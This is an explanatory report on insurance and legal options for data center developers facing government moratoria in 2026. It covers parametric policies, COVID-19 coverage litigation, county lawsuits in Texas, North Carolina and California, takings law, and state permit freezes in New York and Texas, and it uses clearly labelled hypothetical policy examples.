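Two insurance packages designed for data centers went on sale in January 2026. Zurich North America offered Data Center Project Guard to new projects from 1 January, according to Business Insurance's *Zurich launches data center insurance program*, and Descartes Underwriting launched its parametric cover. Both can pay for some delays in which nothing has been damaged, which ordinary builder's risk insurance does not cover.

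| Cover | What makes it pay | Published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, builder's risk | Physical damage, with additions for transit, supply chain and climate control failure | Up to $2 billion |
| Zurich, parametric | Rain or wind, with heat, cold, snow or smoke available as additions | Average of $50,000 a day and $1 million in total |
| Descartes, parametric | The measured strength of a natural event, such as flood depth | Up to $140 million a policy for U.S. earthquakes and hurricanes |
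| Arbol, parametric | A moratorium that outlasts the waiting period | Not published |

Zurich's parametric limit equals 20 days of loss at the maximum daily average. That suits a contractor who loses a few days to storms but not a developer whose whole site closes for months. Even if Zurich agreed to cover moratoria, $1 million would run out in less than a week at the $150,000 a day in the earlier invented example.

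The package also includes an optional 12 months of property cover for a campus that opens in stages, because the builder's risk policy may end before the whole site is running. A one-year moratorium on the remaining buildings could use up all 12 months.

Descartes Underwriting offers far more money and presents its product as a source of quick cash when construction runs late. In its example, a Texas data center company could buy tornado cover that pays according to the storm's intensity and distance from the site. Descartes also suggests using its policies to fill gaps in ordinary insurance, including the initial period of delay for which an owner can't claim.

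Neither package lists government action among its triggers. Zurich and Descartes were already selling parametric cover for construction delay nine months before Arbol. Arbol's cover is new because it uses a moratorium as the trigger.

### Other cover for government halts

No other insurer or broker appears to have publicly launched a policy for data center moratoria as of early December 2026. Insurance Journal lists two more products from large firms, but Everest's EverBuild is an enhanced form of builder's risk insurance, and there is no public sign that Nimbus, from the broker Marsh, pays for a regulatory halt. A big broker could still arrange a one-off policy privately, and it might not become public. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) lists skeptical insurers among developers' latest problems, along with hardware shortages and angry neighbors.

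Some existing insurance covers related risks. American title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in their ownership of land, also sell zoning endorsements. These can cover a developer if the zoning on the policy date turns out not to allow the planned use, but they don't cover changes the county makes later. In Britain, insurers sell developers cover against a court quashing their planning permission, but this doesn't cover a general moratorium.

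The nearest American precedent is the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which allowed the Department of Energy to compensate the owners of up to six new nuclear reactors if regulators missed their own deadlines or lawsuits held up operation. Congress wanted companies to build reactors again, but investors remembered plants that had stood finished but unlicensed. The first two reactors could each receive up to $500 million. The next four could each receive up to $250 million, covering half of their eligible costs after a delay of 180 days.

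Much like Arbol's policy, that program had a waiting period, a defined government delay and a maximum payment, although it reimbursed actual costs instead of paying a fixed sum. It was therefore possible two decades ago to transfer the cost of a domestic regulatory delay, at least with taxpayers bearing the risk, but the program was never open to data centers. Jha's claim is too strong if applied to every kind of contract and insurance, but a developer apparently couldn't buy a ready-made policy against a county moratorium before Arbol offered one.

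### The COVID-19 closure orders

In March 2020, state and local governments across the United States ordered restaurants, gyms and shops to close. Many owners had business interruption insurance and assumed it would pay, but most insurers refused. The owners filed more than 2,000 lawsuits, according to a count by the University of Pennsylvania's law school. The lawsuits were the largest test yet of whether ordinary property insurance covers losses from government orders.

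The typical policy required "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. Owners argued that a restaurant had suffered a physical loss if it couldn't use its dining room. Insurers replied that the room was intact. Federal appeals courts sided with the insurers in nearly every case, as did most state supreme courts that ruled on the question.

New York's highest court sided with insurers in *Consolidated Restaurant Operations v. Westport Insurance* (2024), holding that coverage required either a material change to the property or its complete and persistent loss. A data center developer would have trouble meeting that standard during a moratorium, since it still owns the site and can usually enter it.

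Policyholders did win in a few places. In 2022, Vermont's highest court allowed a shipbuilder's claim to proceed on the theory that the virus had physically altered surfaces in its shipyards. That reasoning does not help a developer, because a county ordinance does not physically alter property.

North Carolina's ruling may be more useful. In *North State Deli v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2024), the state's supreme court held that restaurants had suffered a direct physical loss when government orders took away the use of their property. The policies didn't define the phrase, so the court resolved the ambiguity in the restaurants' favor. A North Carolina developer could try the same argument under a builder's risk policy. But the argument appears untested for moratoria, and the developer would have lost permission to finish a building rather than the use of a finished one. Insurers can also block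 the argument in new policies by defining the phrase or excluding losses from government orders.

Many COVID-19 claims also failed because the policies excluded viruses. That exclusion wouldn't apply to a moratorium claim, but outside North Carolina the damage requirement would probably be enough to defeat it.

Some of these businesses could have bought a policy that didn't require physical damage. In May 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the disease-modeling company Metabiota launched PathogenRx for industries such as hotels, airlines and sports, which lose customers in an outbreak even when their buildings are undamaged. Metabiota estimated the risk and Munich Re supplied the capital. Marsh offered the policy to its clients, but almost none had bought it when COVID-19 arrived less than two years later.

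PathogenRx failed to sell even though it filled a gap in coverage and had the backing of one of the world's largest reinsurers. Companies probably found it hard to justify paying a premium to insure against a disaster that few of their managers had experienced. Arbol has an easier case to make, because developers can read about a new moratorium almost every week. But its customers have to buy before a moratorium begins, while their county still welcomes data centers, much as a hotel chain would have had to buy pandemic insurance in 2018, before Covid.

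## County moratoria challenged in court

Between April and June 2026, developers sued three counties that had paused data centers. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium, and judges ruled against Chatham County, North Carolina, and Imperial County, California. Arbol's policy wasn't on sale yet, but suppose each developer had held the invented policy, which pays $20 million once a moratorium has stopped a project for more than 90 days. The developers in Texas and California would have received nothing. The one in North Carolina would have had to argue about whether the moratorium had stopped its project.

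### Hill County, Texas

In May 2026, Hill County's commissioners voted 3–2 to pause new data centers and power plants outside city limits for up to a year. It appears to have been Texas's first data center moratorium, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit* reported that the county's attorney questioned its legality at the meeting.

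The developer RCM Hill was planning a 1,235-megawatt data center called Project Aquila near the town of Hillsboro. It had worked on the project for more than 16 months and obtained planning approvals from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). It hadn't started building when it sued Hill County, the county's top official and two commissioners in federal court on 27 May for $100 million.

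RCM Hill's main argument was that the county had no power to adopt a moratorium. A county has only the powers its state gives it, and Texas lets cities zone land but generally doesn't let counties do so. The company also argued that the county had taken its property without compensation, because the moratorium made its rights to buy land worthless, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026).

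On 4 June, two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind it. They replaced it with a checklist of requirements for data center developers, which the county's top official, Shane Brassell, thought was on firmer legal ground. The lawsuit continued until RCM Hill dropped it in exchange for $100,000 toward its legal fees. The county took the money from a contingency fund, KXXV reported.

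The hypothetical policy would have paid nothing, even with a 30-day waiting period, because the halt ended about 76 days before the waiting period did. Yet RCM Hill said that even this moratorium threatened serious harm. It said several potential tenants were considering backing out, and it feared missing Batch Zero, a program in which ERCOT studies large new power users as a group. These are a plaintiff's claims, but a two-week halt could set a developer back months if it caused the developer to miss a grid study deadline, and a policy with a waiting period of months would not cover that loss.

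The county could also still slow a project down after the repeal. In nearby Hood County, developers sued for automatic approval of two proposed data centers. A judge dismissed the case in July, so the county could keep reviewing them, according to *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026). The invented policy wouldn't cover a slow review, however long it took, because a review isn't a moratorium.

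### Chatham County, North Carolina

Counties in North Carolina can adopt moratoria, but state law exempts some projects already under way. On 11 February 2026, Chatham County began a 12-month pause on issuing permits for data centers and cryptocurrency mining. The county wanted time to study their effects on water, energy, noise and pollution before approving any, according to its *Data Center Moratorium*.

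The land developer ECO TIP West sued on 23 April. It owns an industrial site of more than 400 acres and plans a data center of about 750 megawatts there, partly for cryptocurrency mining. ECO TIP West has spent more than $11 million on the project, according to its *Complaint* (2026).

The company's case depends heavily on a letter from October 2025. Duke Energy, the local utility, wanted proof that the zoning allowed a data center. ECO TIP's lawyer told the county that the project would lose its place in the queue for power unless the county issued a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. The county issued one the same day. The next day, it added that data processing was allowed "by right" because public water and sewer service were available.

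ECO TIP calls this letter a zoning permit and says it created vested rights. The county had titled it a "Zoning Interpretation". In most states the company would have a weak case without a building permit, but North Carolina law exempts a project from a moratorium if the developer has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid development approval. The main legal question was therefore whether a letter confirming the existing zoning counts as an approval.

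As fallback arguments, ECO TIP claimed that the county broke the state's rules for adopting a moratorium and unlawfully removed a permitted use from ECO TIP's land. It also claimed "permit choice", a developer's right to have its project judged under the rules in force when it applied. ECO TIP asked for damages, legal fees and permission to proceed.

A state judge has since ruled for ECO TIP, but it is unclear whether the ruling exempts only ECO TIP or strikes down the moratorium for every data center developer in the county. The headline of Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* suggests an exemption, but the article's summary says the judge "rejected" the moratorium. A list of local moratoria from the radio station WFAE (2026) says Chatham's expires in February 2027, which fits an exemption better, although the list may predate the ruling.

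The 90-day waiting period ended in mid-May, probably months before the ruling. WilmerHale's review of moratorium lawsuits, which covers events as late as 28 July, includes no decision in the case. The moratorium would therefore still have been in force on day 90, and ECO TIP could have filed a claim.

The insurer might have refused to pay. If ECO TIP was exempt, the moratorium never legally applied to its project, so arguably no covered action had halted it. ECO TIP would reply that the county had enforced the moratorium against it anyway. A developer can't build without permits, even if it has a legal right to them. At the hearing on 11 February, the company asked the commissioners to recognize its exemption, and it later wrote to the county attorney, who rejected the request.

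I think ECO TIP would have the better argument if the policy covered halts in practice, but the insurer would if it covered only moratoria that legally bound the project.

The two sides could avoid the dispute by agreeing in advance that an official's written refusal to process a permit counts as proof of a halt.

The $20 million payment might also have exceeded the loss. It is nearly twice what ECO TIP says it had spent on the whole project. Duke Energy expected to have power for the site between 2028 and 2030, so a pause ending in February 2027 might have delayed the opening only slightly, or not at all if the power came late.

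Some moratoria are less open to dispute. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month moratorium that applies only to projects without building permits, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer that has a permit there can keep working, so it has no loss to claim on its insurance.

Forsyth County, also in North Carolina, rejected a proposed moratorium around the end of September after its attorney warned of legal challenges, according to Laissle (2026), in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*. Taylor (2026) reported in *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* that the chair of Chatham County's board spoke on 28 October at an event calling on the governor to impose a statewide moratorium.

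### Imperial County, California

California counties can freeze a land use through an urgency ordinance, which skips the usual steps for changing zoning. The county must find that there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more projects would result in that threat. The freeze initially lasts 45 days. The county can then extend it by ten months and 15 days, and later by another year.

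On 16 June 2026, Imperial County's supervisors voted unanimously for a 45-day moratorium on data centers. It covered pending and future projects, according to inewsource (2026). Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing was seeking permits for a 330-megawatt data center of about 950,000 square feet, which would be the largest in California. The county had confirmed in September 2025 that the zoning allowed the project by right.

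Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing sued six days after the vote. Its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* (2026) argues that the county never found a real emergency. The law requires a threat that exists now, but the ordinance said that officials were "aware of concerns" about data centers near homes, that new permits "may" conflict with rules under study, and that data centers posed "potential harms". The company also pointed out that the county still allowed chemical plants and rail yards right up to the same property lines.

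In July the supervisors extended the moratorium to June 2027. At a hearing on 28 July, the judge pressed the county to identify the harm that justified it. Imperial County (2026) announced on 28 August that the court had ordered it to set the moratorium aside because the county's findings didn't meet the requirements of state law.

The moratorium had lasted at most 73 days, so the hypothetical policy would have paid nothing. The developer would have lost up to $10.95 million at the earlier example's rate of $150,000 a day. Its actual losses were probably lower, because that rate is for a project already under construction.

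The county then began drafting a replacement to address the judge's objections and was still working on it on 22 September, according to *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026). Under a second moratorium, the developer could qualify after another 18 days if the policy added the two halts together, but would need 91 days if the count restarted.

Despite that court victory, a second judge stopped the project on other grounds. *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026) reported on 9 September that Judge L. Brooks Anderholt had found that the county illegally shielded the project from state environmental review. The county had treated the permits as ministerial, meaning routine approvals that leave officials no discretion. *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review* (Dodd, 2026) reported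 that the judge disagreed and required a full environmental impact report on the whole complex.

Such a review can take a year or more, but the hypothetical policy wouldn't cover the delay because a court order about one project isn't a moratorium.

The terms could also let a developer collect for a moratorium that is not the only thing stopping its project. If the moratorium had survived, the environmental ruling would still have stopped the project by day 85, six days before the moratorium passed the waiting period. The developer could then have claimed $20 million. An insurer could prevent this by requiring that the project be otherwise ready to proceed, but the two sides would then have to investigate what caused the delay.

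### When a court suspends or voids a moratorium

Arbol's published terms don't address what happens when a judge intervenes. The invented policy could produce quite different results depending on its wording.

| What the court does | What the invented policy pays |
|---|---|
| Voids the moratorium on day 73 | Nothing |
| Voids the moratorium on day 100 | $20 million on day 91, though the insurer might try to recover it |
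| Suspends the moratorium on day 60, then restores it on day 120 | $20 million on day 151 if the days add up, or on day 211 if the count restarts |

The second row is difficult because a court may treat a void moratorium as if it had never existed. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing asked for this treatment so that the county would process its applications as though there had been no freeze. An insurer could argue that a moratorium with no legal force was never a covered action and that the developer should return the payout. But the developer still lost 100 days. A buyer would want the policy to count every day officials enforced a moratorium, even if a judge later found it unlawful.

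A court's suspension of a moratorium can also leave a developer worse off than the policy's count of days suggests. The count would stop, but if the county appeals, the site could stay idle because a lender may not want to release money for construction that could soon have to stop again.

Developers can't assume that a judge will end a moratorium. Nashville's council paused data centers until 1 December 2026 after more than 500,000 people signed a petition against a project near the city's zoo. The developer, DC BLOX, sued, arguing that it had vested rights because the zoning allowed a data center when it applied for its permits, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). In October a federal judge largely dismissed the case, partly because the company had been inconsistent about which kind of property interest it claimed, as Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses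 Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported. The dismissal was without prejudice, so DC BLOX may refile.

The policy would be most useful to a developer facing a long moratorium with a weak legal case. A developer with a strong case may get the moratorium lifted before the waiting period ends.

### Compensation for a temporary halt

A developer that defeats a moratorium in court doesn't automatically get paid for the time it lost. The U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can amount to a taking even if the owner keeps the land, but the Supreme Court has made this hard to prove for a temporary halt.

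The leading case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Officials around Lake Tahoe had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land for 32 months while they wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that the government automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their property during that time.

The Tahoe landowners relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, a 1992 decision in which the court held that a regulation removing all economic use of land generally requires compensation. They wanted to apply that rule to the 32 months alone. The court refused, six to three, holding that judges must consider the property over its whole life and that land regains its value once a temporary ban ends. The majority also worried that automatic compensation would make ordinary planning delays too expensive and push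 officials into hasty decisions.

Chief Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that a landowner barred from any use of their land for years suffers the same loss whether the government calls the ban temporary or permanent. He also considered the ban to have lasted longer, almost six years, because a court order had continued to bar use of the land after the moratoria ended.

Under the decision, some moratoria may still require compensation. To decide, a court must weigh three factors from the earlier case *Penn Central* (1978): the regulation's economic impact, how far it interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. The majority added that moratoria longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it set no fixed limit.

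Data center developers could use these factors to support their cases. ECO TIP could argue that the county's letter gave it a reasonable expectation of building. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing says its application was the only one in the county, which might suggest that officials targeted one company instead of planning for the whole area.

The economic factor is harder to satisfy. Owners can still use their land for other purposes under a data center moratorium, and both sites are zoned for industry, so even a permanent ban would probably leave the land with considerable value. RCM Hill claimed that its purchase rights had become worthless, but that would also have been hard to sustain after the county repealed its moratorium two weeks later.

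A successful takings claim might still leave much of the loss uncovered. Courts generally base compensation on the value of the property taken, not on the owner's lost business profits. An award might cover a year's rental value for the land, but not the loss of a tenant that signed elsewhere or of a place in the queue for power.

Other legal claims can bring damages. ECO TIP sought them under a federal civil rights law, alleging that the county had violated its right to due process. To win, a developer usually has to show that it had a protected property right and that the government acted arbitrarily, not just that officials made a legal mistake.

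Developers bear most of the cost of a temporary halt unless a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else. RCM Hill demanded $100 million and recovered $100,000 for legal fees.

A halt without an end date may give a developer a better claim. In *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville*, the city had put a landowner's permit application on indefinite hold, though the law expressly allowed the proposed development. A lower court dismissed the claim as premature because the city had never made a final decision. In August 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the owner could sue without waiting for a final decision (inversecondemnation, 2026). The owner had filed its case in May 2024, so it spent more than two years establishing only that a court could hear its claim.

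## State halts in New York and Texas, and Maine's vetoed bill

A state can delay far more data center projects at once than a county can. In the summer of 2026, New York stopped processing certain environmental permits and Texas stopped approving connections to its power grid, but neither state told builders to stop work. Arbol's published terms cover a moratorium that halts or suspends construction, so a developer in either state could lose many months and still have to argue that its policy applied.

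### New York's Executive Order 62

The New York legislature acted first, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026 by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would impose a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, says in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that it would also require environmental impact assessments, separate electricity and water rates for data centers, and labor protections.

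On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower measure, Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a statewide data center moratorium. It directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to put on hold discretionary permits for building or expanding data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. These may include wetland, air, water and stormwater permits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

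A project is exempt from the pause if the department had already found its application complete when the order took effect. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are also exempt. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* adds that the research exemption covers quantum computing and Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computers for academic research. Towns and counties can still issue zoning approvals and building permits.

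| Proposed data center | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| 100 megawatts, state air permit application incomplete on 14 July | The state holds the application |
| 100 megawatts, state declared the application complete on 1 July | The state can continue its review |
| 100 megawatts, needs only local permits | Probably none |
| 100 megawatts, mainly for university research | Exempt |
| 40 megawatts, state air permit application incomplete on 14 July | None, though the legislature's bill would cover it |

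The threshold depends on how much power the site could use, so a developer can't avoid the order by opening a large campus in stages. But the developer could redesign a 60-megawatt building to use at most 49 megawatts, and the moratorium would no longer stop the project. An insurer might then refuse to pay, even though the redesign cost money and the smaller building will earn less rent.

The order has no set end date and lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees the state's utilities, completes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air quality, noise and nearby communities. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that Hochul expects this to take about a year. But the department must hold a public hearing and accept comments on the study, and the pause continues until it submits the final version and a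 findings statement, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

The order sets deadlines for some related work, but meeting them won't end the pause. According to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), the order gave the department 60 days to open a proceeding on connecting large data centers to the grid. As part of that proceeding, the department must hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and publish a white paper by 12 February 2027.

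In May 2026, New York's grid operator had requests from data centers for nearly 12 gigawatts of power, more than 8 gigawatts of which had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Not all of those projects will need a state permit that the order affects, and some will never be built.

The legislature's bill could still become law. It had not yet reached Hochul's desk on 2 December, when Gonzalez spoke at a rally for stricter rules (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). If Hochul signs it, projects between 20 and 50 megawatts will face a moratorium for the first time. Their developers have a reason to buy insurance now, if Arbol will sell it in a state that already has a moratorium.

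### Does a permit freeze halt construction?

A hypothetical developer is planning a 100-megawatt data center near Buffalo. It owns the land and has local zoning approval, but it hasn't started building because it needs a state air permit for its backup generators. The state is holding its application because it was incomplete on 14 July. Long before the order, the developer bought the invented policy, which has a 90-day waiting period and a $20 million payment.

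The insurer could say that the order halted nothing because construction had not begun. The developer would answer that construction can't lawfully begin, which delays the opening just as much as stopping halfway would. Law firms have described the order in ways that could support either side. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, warn that it "reaches further than its text first suggests". Davis Wright Tremaine emphasizes that the order's effect depends on which permits a project needs, and that it does not prohibit all construction.

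"Suspend" ordinarily implies that something has already started, while "halt data center construction" could also describe a measure that prevents new projects in general. Courts often resolve ambiguous insurance wording in the buyer's favor, as North Carolina's did with the restaurants' COVID-19 claims, but a $20 million payment shouldn't depend on that. The policy could instead list the permits the project still needs and treat a freeze on any of them as a halt.

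It would still be unclear when to start counting. Arbol's published terms refer to how long the covered action stays in effect, which suggests that the count starts on the date of the order. On that basis, the New York moratorium passed the 90-day waiting period on 13 October. But if the state would normally have issued the air permit on 1 December, the developer couldn't have started building until then, and a policy that counted lost construction days wouldn't pay until 2 March 2027.

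Counting from the order is simpler and favors the buyer, who may receive the money before losing any construction time. By October, our Buffalo developer might have lost only a few months of interest on its land and some staff costs. An insurer worried about overpaying could set a smaller payout for projects still waiting for permits and a larger one for those under construction. That would match the developer's losses more closely without having to measure them.

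Because the order has no end date, the developer also can't tell how much of its loss the $20 million would cover. A lawsuit could end the pause before the state finishes its study. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order's unsettled legal questions include whether the governor has the authority to suspend permit processing and whether developers that have already invested heavily have vested rights.

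### The Texas grid freeze

Texas had been much friendlier to the industry. Governor Greg Abbott said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development", according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026). By June 2026, Abbott was facing reelection and growing anger over data centers, and he was telling regulators to make the centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need.

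On 3 August Abbott went further and ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection through ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. He gave the order in a letter to ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission, the state's electricity regulator. They had to finish the audit "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward", according to the order as quoted in the law firm Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026).

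The freeze rests on a governor's letter, not a new law. In the letter, Abbott justified the audit partly by citing incomplete compliance with a reporting requirement in the state's budget act. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, had asked lawmakers in July for more authority over data centers, and Troutman Pepper Locke expects the commission to seek it when the legislature meets in January 2027. Regulators obeyed Abbott's letter the same day, but an insurance policy that covered only statutes, ordinances and executive orders might not cover it.

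The audit covers about 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, which together would need 200 gigawatts, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Each developer must disclose its tax incentives, water source, cooling technology, owners, effects on the community and how much it will rely on the grid instead of on-site power. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that the freeze doesn't affect data centers already operating.

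The Texas halt lasts until the audit is complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) states that a project that doesn't comply won't get a connection. For that developer, a temporary halt would become a refusal of a single project, which Arbol's published terms don't cover. If the refusal came before day 91, the insurer could argue that the moratorium had ended too early to trigger a payout.

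ERCOT said on 20 August that it would finish the audit in December and approve no large data centers until after the November election, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. It isn't clear whether ERCOT had finished the audit by early December, or when approvals will resume. Abbott lost the election, and a new governor takes office in January. Abbott imposed the freeze by letter, so the next governor could probably lift or extend it the same way.

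### Building without a power connection

Suppose a developer had already poured the foundations for a 300-megawatt campus outside Dallas when Abbott sent the letter. If ERCOT kept to its timetable, the freeze exceeded the hypothetical policy's waiting period on 2 November, the day before the election. But the developer could keep building throughout, because it had local permits and the letter only stopped it from getting power.

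The insurer would have a stronger case for denying a claim in Texas than in New York, because the Dallas developer can finish the entire building, while the Buffalo developer can't begin without its air permit. A finished data center without power earns nothing, but that loss comes from a late power connection, and the published terms refer to construction.

The developer's lender might refuse to release more money until ERCOT approved the connection. Work would then stop, but the developer would have to show that the moratorium had halted construction by causing the lender to withhold the money. The insurer could reply that another lender would have kept funding the project, or that the developer could have built its own power plant. A Texas buyer would be better off if the policy named approval of a grid connection as a separate trigger.

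*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is about $300 million per gigawatt, or $90 million for our 300-megawatt campus. The hypothetical policy would cover less than a quarter of that loss. The estimate is an upper figure from the first week of the freeze, and costs will vary widely between projects, but even a third of the $90 million would exceed the payment.

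Losing a place in the grid queue could do more damage than the months of delay. ERCOT had planned to tell developers on 7 August whether they had qualified for Batch Zero, the group study that the Hill County developer had feared missing, but it postponed the whole process on the day of Abbott's letter. Projects in Batch Zero could get most of the power available between now and 2032, while later ones may wait years for new transmission lines, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*.

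A delay that affects every project equally doesn't change their order in the queue. But if the audit's new requirements pushed the Dallas campus into a later batch, it might wait until the 2030s for power. That wait could cost many times more than the freeze, but the insurance would pay the same fixed amount.

### The pause on Texas environmental permits

Abbott widened the moratorium on 21 September by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits for data center projects until the grid and water audits were complete. This brought it closer to New York's measure, although it had no published size threshold and its end depended on the audits. Foxhall's *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported that the commission had resumed permitting by 17 November, two weeks after Abbott's defeat. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming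 environmental permits for data centers* (2026) described the change as an end to the governor's directive.

The pause had lasted at most 57 days, so it would not have triggered the hypothetical policy on its own. It also overlapped with the grid freeze, so adding the two halts would count the shared days twice. A developer that needed both an air permit and a grid connection had one continuous delay that began on 3 August.

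There is also some doubt about how fully Texas enforced the pause. The advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker found 35 permitting actions by state regulators in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The environmental commission replied that it was complying with the directive (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Both could be right if the 35 actions included steps short of issuing a permit, which Abbott's order may have allowed.

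Texas presents an insurer with the reverse of the problem in Chatham County, where officials enforced a moratorium against a developer that a judge later exempted. In Texas, a developer might receive its permit while a moratorium that supposedly covered it was still in force. If the policy paid whenever the governor's order stayed in effect past the waiting period, that developer could collect without having been delayed. The insurer could prevent this by requiring a letter from the agency confirming that the agency had stopped work on the application.

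### Maine's vetoed bill

Maine almost adopted a statewide moratorium three months before New York. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers of at least 20 megawatts until 1 November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). The bill was stricter than New York's order because it would have stopped local approvals as well as state ones.

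Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. She objected that it did not exempt a $550 million data center in Jay, a town that had recently lost its paper mill, and said she would have signed it with that exemption. The developer expected the project to create up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto, as Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported, and the override failed.

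The hypothetical policy would have paid nothing in Maine because no moratorium took effect. If lawmakers had added the exemption, the Jay developer would have received nothing, while a competitor elsewhere in the state could have claimed $20 million. If the bill had become law as written, the payment would have been less than 4% of the Jay project's value.

On the day she vetoed the bill, Mills signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs, and she wrote that the state should begin studying their effects "without delay", according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The exclusion isn't a moratorium, although losing a tax break can make a project unprofitable.

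### The cost of waiting for a bill

A proposed moratorium can slow a developer down before anyone votes on it. In an example with invented figures, a developer in Maine expects a decision on a bill like LD 307 within three months. If it stops work until then, it will spend $900,000 on staff and an extension of its land option. If it keeps working and the bill becomes law, it will have wasted $3 million on designs and deposits.

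Waiting costs $900,000 whether or not the bill passes. Continuing costs nothing if the bill fails and $3 million if it passes, so the two choices cost the same on average when the bill has a 30% chance of passing. If the chance is higher, a developer that cares only about average cost should wait. If the bill then fails, as Maine's did, the developer has lost $900,000 and has no claim, because the policy covers moratoria and none was enacted.

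Insurance could still help, even without paying out, by letting the developer keep working. If the developer had bought the policy before anyone proposed the bill, it would know that a moratorium lasting more than 90 days would bring it $20 million, far more than the $3 million it stood to waste.

Buying the policy after the bill appeared would be less attractive. With a 30% chance of passage, the insurer's expected payout would be $6 million, so it would have to charge at least that much to protect $3 million of spending. The developer could ask for a smaller payout of $3 million, but the premium would be at least $900,000, which is as much as waiting would cost.

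By 2 December, 181 days had passed since New York's legislature approved its bill, twice the waiting period in the hypothetical policy. During that time, the owner of a proposed 30-megawatt data center did not know whether the state would freeze the project's permits, and none of those days would count toward a claim.

### The national count and federal proposals

*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported at the end of June that local governments had adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026. By early August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). The total of nearly 500 communities on 7 October appears to be the latest national count.

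The number has probably passed 550 since then. Strisker's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026), a newsletter on local regulation, reported that eight more jurisdictions approved moratoria in one week of September. The rise from 300 to 500 between June and October implies about 14 a week, although the two totals may not use the same definitions. At eight to 14 a week, the count would reach 560 to 620 by early December. Fewer are in force, because some have expired and others, like Hill County's, ended early.

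Most local moratoria seem to stop very little. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that they have delayed 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with the 38 gigawatts that the industry expects to open in 2027. The count of three seems low because developers in Texas, North Carolina, California and Tennessee have all sued over moratoria, so it probably uses a strict definition of delay. But many communities have no project to stop. Data Center Watch (2026) observed in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments were increasingly adopting restrictions before developers had proposed anything.

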